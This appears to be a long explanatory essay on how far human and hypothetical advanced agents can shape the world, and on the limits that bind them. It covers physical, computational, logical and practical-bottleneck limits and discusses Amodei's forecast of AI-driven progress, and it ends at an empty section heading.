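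In 1900, the mass of human-made objects was about 3% of the mass of living things. It then doubled roughly every 20 years, while the mass of living things changed little, and the two became equal at about 1.1 trillion tonnes in 2020, give or take six years. By then, buildings and infrastructure weighed more than all trees and shrubs, and plastic weighed twice as much as all animals. People were adding about 30 billion tonnes a year, which for each person is more than their body weight every week.

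The date depends on what one counts. Including the water in living things moves it later, to around 2037. If only dry mass is counted, adding discarded waste moves it earlier, to around 2013. By any of these counts, the change took little more than a century.

As Deutsch argued about the Sun, something's mass is a poor guide to how much it controls. A tonne of gravel does much less than a tonne of bacteria. Also, nobody was trying to make the world's buildings heavier than its trees; people wanted individual roads and apartment blocks. In the next two cases, people did set out to achieve a particular global result.

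### Ozone and smallpox

The ozone layer absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1970s chemists realised that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and every country eventually joined.

Newman, Oman and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009). Their model combined ozone chemistry with atmospheric circulation, and they let the production of ozone-destroying chemicals grow by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of the world's 1980 ozone was gone by 2020, and 67% by 2065. The Antarctic ozone hole, which in reality opens each spring, lasted all year.

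In their 2022 scientific assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and its partners expected ozone in the actual world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the globe and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. Sunlight and chemistry are the same in both worlds, so the difference is due to what people did.

It is less certain how much of this is due to the treaty. The simulation assumes that people would have let CFC production grow by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years, even as the damage became obvious. They might well have cut production later without the protocol. The simulation therefore measures the effect of limiting CFCs compared with never limiting them, which is probably larger than the effect of the treaty alone.

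People can see their effect on smallpox without a simulation, by comparing what the disease did when left alone with what it does now. When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign in 1967, smallpox was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The campaign started with mass vaccination, but it came to rely on finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating everyone around it so that the virus could not spread. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

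The eradication of smallpox depended on a decision that could easily have gone the other way. Donald Henderson, who directed the campaign, recalled that its budget passed the World Health Assembly with only two votes more than it needed. Eradication also depended on facts about the virus. Smallpox infects only humans, its rash makes cases easy to recognise, and one vaccination protects a person for years. Yellow fever has a good vaccine too, but its virus also circulates among wild monkeys, so vaccinating people can't eradicate it.

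The remaining official stocks of smallpox virus are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The two governments now decide whether to keep or destroy them.

### Warming that almost nobody wants

The ozone layer's recovery and the end of smallpox are examples of steering, because the people who caused these changes intended them. Global warming is an example of influence without much steering, because human activity determines the temperature but hardly anyone burns coal to make the planet hotter.

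Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports each year on how far they are from meeting these goals, and Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives its latest figures. The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Emissions would have to fall by 45% by 2035 to follow the path closest to 1.5°C that UNEP still considers achievable, but governments' pledges would cut them by only 11–15%, leaving a gap of roughly 18 to 20 billion tonnes a year.

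A separate UN count shows an even larger shortfall. Pledges would cut emissions by 6% from 2019 levels by 2035, compared with the 60% needed to limit warming to 1.5°C, according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026).

Governments are also doing less than they pledged. UNEP projects warming of up to 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards, and 2.1°C if they also meet their long-term net-zero targets.

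One objection is that people are getting what they really want. They say they want a stable climate, but they also want cheap energy, and perhaps their behaviour shows that they value the energy more. This is partly right, because warming is a side effect of things people do want. An agent that ruled the whole world might knowingly accept some warming in exchange for cheap energy, and its values would still determine the temperature even though warming wasn't its aim.

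But no such agent exists, and the people who decide how much to emit don't face that choice. According to UNEP, five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. A country responsible for 1% of those emissions could therefore eliminate them entirely for five years and prevent about 0.001°C of warming. It would pay the whole cost, while almost all of the benefit would go to other countries. Every government could prefer a world in which everyone cuts emissions and still find that cutting its own is a bad bargain. Their choices then don't reveal how much warming they would choose if they could decide together. (Competition can make this worse, when a country that cuts emissions loses business to one that doesn't.)

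Under the Paris Agreement, each nation decides on its own climate actions, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026). Together, these decisions don't form a coordinated plan. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies and finds that global action has essentially stalled for five years because positive and negative moves have cancelled each other out.

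A single government's goals can still affect the total. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if governments kept their pledges, and the figure rose to 2.6°C a year later. NDTV attributes the rise partly to the United States formally leaving the Paris Agreement and partly to researchers revising past emissions upwards. A change of government in one country can therefore alter the forecast, but it doesn't give any country the climate it wants.

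The Montreal Protocol shows that separate governments can sometimes steer a global outcome together. But phasing out CFCs was much easier than phasing out fossil fuels would be. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes were becoming available. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Fossil fuels provide most of the world's energy and are much harder to replace.

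Staying below 1.5°C of warming was once feasible, but governments failed to coordinate for decades, so even complete agreement would now come too late. On UNEP's lowest path, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That return would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and UNEP is unsure whether this is possible.

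### Searching for engineering around other stars

If capability keeps growing, its effects might eventually be visible from other parts of the galaxy. In 1960, Dyson suggested how astronomers could look for them. A civilisation could surround its star with solar collectors, now called a Dyson sphere. Using energy doesn't destroy it, so the collectors would eventually have to release as much power as they absorbed, mostly as heat. At around room temperature they would glow in the mid-infrared, so the star would look unusually dim in visible light and unusually bright in infrared.

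Searching for a civilisation's waste heat doesn't require knowing what the energy is for, but it only works if the civilisation uses a great deal of energy. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, roughly one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output, and nobody at another star could detect the waste heat from that.

The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) looked for civilisations that convert much of a whole galaxy's starlight into heat. In the third paper of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies in data from NASA's WISE infrared telescope. None emitted enough infrared for a civilisation to be converting more than 85% of its starlight into heat. Only 50 emitted enough to be consistent with more than 50%, and natural dust can produce the same glow. One of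 the 50 is Arp 220, a well-known galaxy full of dust heated by young stars.

If a fraction *f* of galaxies had civilisations above the 85% level, the chance of finding none in 100,000 would be roughly (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once *f* exceeds about 0.00003, so probably fewer than one in 33,000 of these galaxies contains such a civilisation. The evidence against civilisations that use less energy is much weaker. One that used a tenth of its galaxy's starlight could easily be mistaken for ordinary dust, and one that used 1% of each star's output for star-lifting would be even harder to notice.

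Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, searched for partly built Dyson spheres around stars in the Milky Way. *Project Hephaistos – II* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) combined visible and infrared measurements of about five million stars. Seven candidates, all small, dim red stars, remained after the team removed stars with dust around them, blended images and other false alarms.

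Ren, Garrett and Siemion found a likely explanation for three of the seven in *Background contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2024). Each had a radio source close to it in the sky, probably a distant, dusty galaxy whose infrared light had mixed with the star's. Sharper radio images of one candidate later showed that its neighbour was a galaxy with an active black hole at its centre. The other four had no known radio source nearby, but Ren and colleagues estimated that such galaxies are common enough for chance alignments to explain all seven, so none of the candidates is good evidence of engineering.

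Physical limits that prevented anyone from engineering whole stars would explain these results. But, as with Deutsch's count of star colours, the explanation might instead be that civilisations are rare, short-lived, uninterested, or waiting for a colder universe before using their energy.

But an explanation based on values works only if nearly all civilisations stay uninterested in collecting starlight for a very long time, whereas a physical limit would apply to all of them automatically. In the first G-HAT paper, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) warn against the "monocultural fallacy" of assuming that every member of every civilisation behaves the same way. A few exceptions could still become visible, since they estimate that a single civilisation could spread across a galaxy in under a billion years, a small part of most galaxies' ages. So if the universe contains many long-lived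 civilisations, the searches are some evidence for a shared limit, or for goals that almost all of them come to share. If it contains very few, there may have been nobody to find, and the results are little evidence of what a capable civilisation could do.

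## Which limits bind every agent, however capable?

Astronomers have found no engineered stars. A physical limit can explain this only if no civilisation could get around it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, lists six kinds of limit that would hold even for a machine that outperformed large organisations of human experts.

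| Kind of limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of light; the least energy, most speed and most memory a computer can have |
| Real time | Experiments on weather, organisms or societies that no simulation can replace |
| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that would need unlimited space or energy; the time that building takes |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements, which limit prediction and control |
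| Complexity | Problems that take too much computation |
| Logic | Questions that no procedure can answer |

Experiments and construction take much longer in some projects than in others. The other limits are more general, and several of the physical ones have exact formulas.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information, a single 0 or 1. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states of the memory become one. The laws of physics don't let the difference between those states vanish. It has to pass into the surroundings, where it appears as heat. The minimum is

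*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

Erasing one bit at room temperature, about 300 kelvins, takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer running on one watt at that temperature can't erase more than 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second, however good its design. At a hundredth of a kelvin, roughly the temperature inside some quantum computers, the minimum is 30,000 times smaller. But a refrigerator in a warm room has to pump the heat out, and that work brings the total back to at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Cooling saves energy only where the surroundings are already cold. As Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, the most efficient way to cool a computer is to connect it to the coldest thing available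 in nature.

Landauer's limit applies only to the part of computing that erases information. A machine that adds 2 and 3, keeps the 5 and discards the rest has lost information, because 1 and 4 would have left the same result. In reversible computing, a machine instead keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until its memory is as it started. The laws of physics set no minimum energy for each of these steps. However, Sandberg and colleagues note that every real machine makes errors and that correcting them requires erasure. Creating blank memory also requires erasure. Reversible computing can therefore greatly reduce the energy used for thinking, but it can't avoid using energy indefinitely.

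### Speed, memory and the ultimate laptop

Energy also limits how fast anything can compute. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with energy *E* can pass through at most 4*E*/*h* fully distinguishable states a second, where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One joule allows 6 × 10³³ changes a second. Hans Bremermann had derived a similar limit in the 1960s, that a mass *m* can process at most *mc*²/*h* bits a second, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for each kilogram.

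A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at Bremermann's limit and testing one key per bit, could try every 256-bit encryption key in under three minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take more than 10⁷¹ years. No agent will ever break a good 512-bit cipher by trying every key, though it might steal the key or find a flaw in the cipher.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found the corresponding limit on memory in 1981. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits, where *ħ* is *h* divided by 2π. Only a black hole reaches this limit. For one kilogram in one litre, the limit is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

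Seth Lloyd combined these limits in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). He imagined a one-kilogram, one-litre laptop that converted all its mass into energy for computing. It would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 2 × 10³¹ bits, at a temperature of several hundred million degrees. Each bit would change about ten billion times in the time light took to cross the machine, so its parts would have to work almost independently. Compressing the laptop into a black hole would let its parts work in step, but would cut its memory to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. The better design depends on whether the owner wants many separate calculations or one long chain of them.

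The table compares these ceilings with current hardware, using Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, and one of the largest solid-state drives.

| Quantity | Ceiling | Current hardware | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy at room temperature | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased | 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation | About 10⁸ |
| Speed of a one-kilogram computer | 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second | 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second | About 10³⁵ |
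| Memory of a one-kilogram computer | 2 × 10³¹ bits | 10¹⁵ bits | About 10¹⁶ |

The comparison is rough. One operation on the chip probably erases hundreds or thousands of bits, which would shrink the first ratio to about a million or less, and nobody knows how to compute with a fireball. DNA, which can hold about 4 × 10²⁴ bits per kilogram, is a more realistic guide to how much storage could improve.

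Yampolskiy (2017) argues in *The Singularity May Be Near* that physical limits on intelligence may be too far away to matter in practice. This looks right for speed. Genewein and colleagues report that hardware improvements have multiplied the computing a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year for six decades. If speed per kilogram grew at that rate, reaching Lloyd's ceiling would take about 200 years. But if energy efficiency improved equally fast, ordinary chips would reach Landauer's limit in only about 30 years. After that, an agent that wanted more computing would need reversible machines, colder surroundings or more power.

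### The shrinking region within reach

No influence can travel faster than light, which moves at 300,000 kilometres a second. Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres a second, is about 18,000 times slower. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a signal sent today will never reach the most distant galaxies, even at the speed of light.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "affectable universe" for the region that people could still influence. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), he puts its present radius at about 16.5 billion light years, compared with 46 billion for the observable universe. That makes it less than 5% of the observable universe by volume, though it still contains some 20 billion galaxies. Measured in today's distances, the radius shrinks by one light year for every year of delay. The volume therefore shrinks by about one part in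 5.5 billion a year, a loss of three or four galaxies that no later invention could bring back within reach.

Slower travel delays a civilisation's expansion and also reduces how much matter it can ever reach. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation expanding at 99% of the speed of light could reach galaxies about 13 billion light years away. At half the speed of light, it could reach only 4 billion light years and would get one thirty-sixth as much matter. It could send some of this matter home before the expansion of the universe carried it out of reach. They calculate that even colonists who travelled at almost the speed of light would burn most of what they found as fuel for the return, and that only 7.7% of the reachable mass would arrive. That would still be about 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster, the large group of galaxies where the civilisation began.

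How much the expansion of the universe matters to a civilisation depends on what it wants. In roughly 100 billion years, expansion will have isolated each group of galaxies that gravity holds together. A civilisation that wants as many happy lives as possible can settle distant galaxies anyway, because the lives are worth just as much to it after contact ends. One that values knowledge shared among all its members gains little from settling beyond its own supercluster. One that fears invasion might welcome the growing distances.

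### Can life continue for ever?

Some goals, such as surviving forever, have no upper limit. Dyson calculated that surviving forever might be possible, assuming that consciousness depends on structure rather than flesh, so that beings could rebuild themselves to suit the cold. He also assumed that a creature copied into a form suited to half the temperature would live at half the speed without noticing any difference. Each of its moments would then use half as much energy and come half as often, so it would need only a quarter of the power.

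A creature can't live forever just by cooling itself, because it has to get rid of its waste heat. The heat it produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls with the cube, so below a certain temperature it would make heat faster than it could radiate it. Dyson's solution was for the creature to live in bursts and hibernate between them, still radiating heat while it slept.

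In his worked example, both the temperature and the fraction of time awake fall in proportion to *t*^(−3/8), where *t* is the age of the universe. The pace of experience is proportional to their product, so it falls as *t*^(−3/4), while power use falls as *t*^(−9/8). Over all future time, total experience grows without limit, while total energy use approaches a finite value.

When the universe is 256 times its present age, for example, such a society will be awake an eighth of the time and will have used half its energy. By then it will have experienced as much as it would have at its original pace in 12 times the universe's present age. The next quarter of its energy will provide as much experience as 48 times the present age, and the next eighth will provide as much as 192 times. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on about as much energy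 as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

Dyson wanted people to have endlessly growing memories, because he thought immortality would hardly be worthwhile for someone who had to keep erasing old memories. A digital memory made from a fixed number of atoms eventually fills up, so he suggested storing information in a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars, which people could measure to more and more decimal places as the universe expanded.

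In 1998, astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that this makes eternal life impossible. One reason is that an accelerating universe never cools completely. Its horizon emits faint radiation, whose temperature Sandberg and colleagues put at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. At that minimum temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of erasures.

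Krauss and Starkman also raised objections that would apply even if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, which uses energy. A machine of fixed size has discrete quantum energy levels, so when it gets cold enough, it can no longer move between them and stops computing.

Dyson replied that the argument works against digital life, but that analog life, which would store and process information in continuous quantities, could escape it. His scheme still fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, a point for which *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which recounts the debate, cites Dyson himself. Noyes and Lindesay explain in *Scientific Eschatology* that analog memory would fail too, because the region inside the horizon can take only a finite number of distinguishable states and so can hold only a finite amount of information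 in any form. The distant stars whose angles might have stored the information will also have passed out of sight.

Noyes and Lindesay hope that a clever society could focus the horizon's radiation on a boiler and run an engine forever. That can't work if the horizon has the same temperature in every direction, because focusing heat never makes the target hotter than the source. Their other hope, that the acceleration might not last, is harder to dismiss. In 2025, the DESI survey of galaxies found inconclusive evidence that the cause of the acceleration is weakening.

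If the acceleration does continue, it limits only agents with very large ambitions. The Earth's mass, converted entirely into energy and used at the lowest temperature, would be enough for about 2 × 10⁹⁴ bit erasures. Dyson estimated that a second of human experience involves about 10²³ bits. At that rate, the Earth alone could in principle sustain one person's experience for more than 10⁶³ years, though not forever.

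### Waiting for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy in the cold, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible seems to have a reason to wait until the universe is colder. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, the biologists' word for sleeping through a hot summer. They proposed that astronomers may see no aliens because old civilisations claimed their territory long ago and then went dormant.

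The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvins and will fall to its final temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then be enough to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth could eventually power more computation than the whole observable universe could today. Sandberg and colleagues expect practical problems well before then. In their more realistic scenario, a civilisation wakes in about 270 billion years, at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin, and runs a supercluster on ten billion watts, the output of a large power plant.

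The hypothesis depends on a civilisation's goals as well as on physics. Sandberg and colleagues argue that more computing would help with nearly any goal, and that an advanced civilisation would have little reason to be impatient, especially if it could pause its experience while waiting. But they recognise that exceptions, even an impatient group within a patient civilisation, could undermine this explanation too.

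In a 2019 comment, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel argued that the paper wrongly assumes a computer can get rid of disorder only by heating the background radiation. Erasing a bit moves disorder somewhere else, and anything that isn't yet as disordered as it could be can absorb it. Today's universe contains enormous amounts of such material, which can absorb one bit of disorder for each bit erased. This ratio doesn't improve as the universe cools, so a civilisation that wants to compute has no need to wait.

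Sandberg and colleagues had already noted that erasure could use up a resource other than energy, such as a collection of particles whose spins all point the same way. They thought that making such a collection would take work unless nature had left one untapped. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel argue that nature has left plenty of usable order. Their objection is convincing. It leaves Landauer's formula unchanged, but it removes the main reason to sleep and makes order, rather than energy, the resource that limits computation.

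### Why control can succeed where prediction fails

No amount of computing can make up for measurements that aren't accurate enough. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size *δ* and doubles every day, it reaches size *Δ* after log₂(*Δ*/*δ*) days.

Suppose the villagers' forecast of the river starts with an error of a thousandth of a mark, and the error doubles daily. After ten days the forecast is wrong by about a whole mark. Measuring a million times more accurately would give them only 20 more days. To forecast a year ahead, they would need to start with an error below 10⁻¹⁰⁹ marks, and if a mark is ten centimetres, that is far smaller than a proton. No agent could measure a river that precisely. Meteorologists think that the real limit for predicting the weather on a particular day is about two weeks. (This doesn't prevent climate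 forecasts, which concern averages over many days.)

But the villagers may not need the forecast. Suppose they want the river at 20 marks and have strong pumps and a gauge accurate to a hundredth of a mark. Each morning they correct the level to within a hundredth of a mark, and by the next morning the error has doubled to at most two hundredths. The river stays within two hundredths of a mark of its target for as long as they keep this up. They therefore know how high the river will be on a given day next year, even though they can't predict how hard the pumps will work that day.

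The data-rate theorem from control theory explains the difference. To stabilise a system whose errors double every day, a controller needs at least one bit of new information a day. To predict the same system a year ahead, a forecaster needs 365 extra bits of precision, one for each doubling, all in the first measurement.

Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to use tiny adjustments to hold a chaotic system close to a regular pattern. William Ditto and colleagues soon did this with a magnetic ribbon that was wobbling chaotically.

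Stabilising a system still requires corrections that are strong enough, applied in the right places, and made in time. If the villagers' corrections took effect ten days late, an error of a hundredth of a mark would grow to ten marks before they did. The atmosphere would be much harder to control than a river or a ribbon, because separate errors grow in a vast number of places at once.

### Hard problems and easy cases

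Some problems are hard because they have so many possible answers. The number of routes a salesman could take to visit 24,978 places in Sweden and return home is almost 99,000 digits long. If Lloyd's laptop had been running since the Big Bang, it would have performed only about 10⁶⁸ operations, so no physical computer could check the routes one at a time.

Yet researchers have solved this problem. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a saving of less than 0.01%. Proving that Helsgaun's route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years of work by one computer. A salesman who didn't need that certainty could have used the route in 2003.

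The general problem of finding the shortest route belongs to a large family for which nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but they haven't proved it. This is the famous question of whether P equals NP: whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Even a proof that no such method exists would concern the worst cases. The cases that agents meet often have some structure to exploit, or allow an answer that is nearly as good. (Good ciphers are an exception, because their designers deliberately choose problems with no such shortcut.)

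Computational limits that rest on conjectures are less secure than the speed of light. For 25 years many researchers relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a long list of simple conditions. The hypothesis holds that any method needs about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, treats the hypothesis as refuted, although its author had not personally verified the proof. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review.

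The new method reduces the exponent from *cn* to roughly a constant times *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*). This is a major theoretical advance, but the ratio of the exponent to *n* falls extremely slowly as *n* grows. If the constant were one, with natural logarithms, the method would start to beat the best older ones only at about 10⁷⁹ variables, almost as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the hypothesis's originators, told AFP in an interview carried by The Standard that he expected no immediate consequences for almost all people. Better versions may follow, and the result does not settle whether P equals NP.

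A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic claimed to have proved a new limit. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that their proofs concern easily defined algebraic expressions that no efficient series of additions and multiplications can compute. Software has checked Anthropic's proof, but Root.cz found no public record of a full review by human experts.

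### Questions that no procedure can answer

Logic sets limits that don't depend on speed or memory. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. If someone had written a checker that could do this, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run for ever. The checker would be wrong about this program, so it can't exist.

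This rules out a method that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. But most people only want to know about a particular program, and many programs are easy to settle. An engineer who needs certainty can write only programs that are sure to stop, for example by building in a countdown. Like the villagers with their pumps, the engineer controls the system instead of trying to predict what an arbitrary program will do.

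Yampolskiy accepts that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but points out that a machine doesn't have to solve them to count as superintelligent. He is less convincing when he suggests that quantum computers would avoid most of the limits from computational complexity. Nobody knows an efficient quantum algorithm for the general travelling salesman problem, and no computer, quantum or ordinary, can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop.

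### From general limits to particular feats

Genewein and colleagues warn that their list doesn't make it easy to predict whether a particular feat is possible, such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times.

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for removing carbon dioxide from the air, which is one part of restoring the climate. At today's concentration, the minimum is about 0.45 billion joules a tonne. The atmosphere holds roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes more than it did before industry, so removing the excess would take at least 5 × 10²⁰ joules, a little less than humanity now uses in a year. Real machines need many times the minimum, and the oceans would release more carbon dioxide as the air was cleared. The limit shows that physics allows the removal, but not that anyone could build enough machines or would agree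 to pay for them.

The brain shows that matter can support a human mind on 20 watts. But a simulation of one might have to track every molecule or only the signals between cells, and these would require vastly different amounts of computing. Until someone knows how much detail is necessary, we can't tell whether the limits on computation allow such a simulation. No known law prevents a body that takes in food and gives off heat from repairing the damage of ageing indefinitely, but someone would still have to discover how to make the repairs.

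Some extinct species may be impossible to restore because the information needed to recreate them is gone. Scientists can still read DNA from passenger pigeons in museums, but a beetle that died out in a felled forest before anyone collected one may have left no recoverable trace. A sufficiently capable agent could perhaps fill the forest with new beetles, which would satisfy someone who wanted a rich forest, but not someone who wanted the original beetle, because the agent would have no way of knowing what to make.

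## How quickly can limits of time, energy and materials be relaxed?

No law of nature stops the village from having its reservoir, but the reservoir still takes six years. Suppose surveying and design take one year, and digging and pouring concrete take five. A machine that did the surveying and design in an afternoon would only cut the total to five years. Construction is the *bottleneck*, the slowest necessary step, so it limits the pace however fast the other steps become. What a capable agent can do within a decade depends heavily on bottlenecks and on whether it can find a way round them.

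### Amdahl's formula

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. The formula that bears his name applies to any job whose steps follow one another. If a fraction *p* of the original time goes on steps that become *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

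If 90 hours of work in a 100-hour job go 100 times faster, they shrink to 0.9 hours. The other ten hours don't change, so the job takes 10.9 hours and is about 9 times faster. Making the same steps 1,000 times faster makes the whole job only 9.9 times faster, and no further speedup of those steps can make it more than 10 times faster. Halving the other ten hours instead would cut the job from 10.9 hours to 5.9, making it about 17 times faster than at the start.

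### Ways round the slow step

Amdahl's formula assumes that the job keeps the same steps. But villagers who can't wait for a reservoir might buy pumps, or pay the town upstream to hold water behind its dam. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0.5, a 10% rise in an input's relative price makes producers use about 5% less of it relative to other inputs. At σ = 2, they use about 20% less.

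Suppose thinking accounts for 90% of a project's cost and physical work for 10%. Thinking then becomes *A* times as plentiful, while physical work stays the same. In the standard model, output is multiplied by

(0.9*A*^ρ + 0.1)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

(At σ = 1 this becomes *A*^0.9.)

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times as much thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
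| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 63 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 83 times | No ceiling |

The row for 0.5 is Amdahl's formula again. Two forecasters who agree on how clever machines will become can still predict results that differ by a factor of 35 if they disagree about whether cleverness can substitute for physical work.

The elasticity also tends to rise with time. A laboratory that runs out of mice this week has to wait for more, but over ten years it might learn to get the same answers from human tissue grown in dishes. A bottleneck's shadow price goes up as everything around it gets faster, which gives people a reason to find substitutes.

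### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, built his forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) around this problem. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs in millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He compares it to an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from another pilot. He argues that we should ask how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He lists five things that could hold such an AI back.

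- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists already have more theories than their measurements can choose between, and greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
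- People impose limits through laws, habits and governments. Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but had much less impact than they could have.
- Physical laws are absolute.

In his view intelligence will at first run into all of these and then increasingly get round them, except for the physical laws.

He applies this to biology, where he once worked. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. His main evidence is that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in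 bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.

By Amdahl's formula, 100 years of progress can fit into 10 only if at most 10% of the original time is irreducible. Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years could fit into one, which would require at most 1%, but he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. These views are consistent because irreducible delays limit how quickly each project can finish, but not how many projects can run at once. If a discovery needs ten rounds of experiments and each round takes six months, it takes five years however many scientists join in, but a thousand laboratories could make a thousand such discoveries in the same five years. They would need a thousand sets of equipment, so working in parallel replaces some of the shortage of time with a shortage of materials.

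Sceptics can reply that hindsight makes the CRISPR example look too easy. Biologists in the 1980s had thousands of odd facts about bacteria, and somebody had to test many of them to find the one that mattered. Medical trials also take time. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks it could have taken two, but those trials were quick partly because the vaccines worked so well and the virus was so widespread. A drug that slows ageing might take decades to test unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. Amodei recognises this and hopes AI will help find one.

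Other critics think he is too cautious. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, objects that he describes something like top scientists working much faster and gives no reason for AI to stop improving at that level. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI probably will improve itself, but that factors other than intelligence will limit the effect. That answer is incomplete because he assumes that each discovery needs a minimum number of experimental rounds. Nobody has measured this number, and a better scientist may need fewer rounds. If three were enough instead of ten, the five-year discovery would take 18 months. His tenfold figure is best read as an informed guess about that number.

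### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

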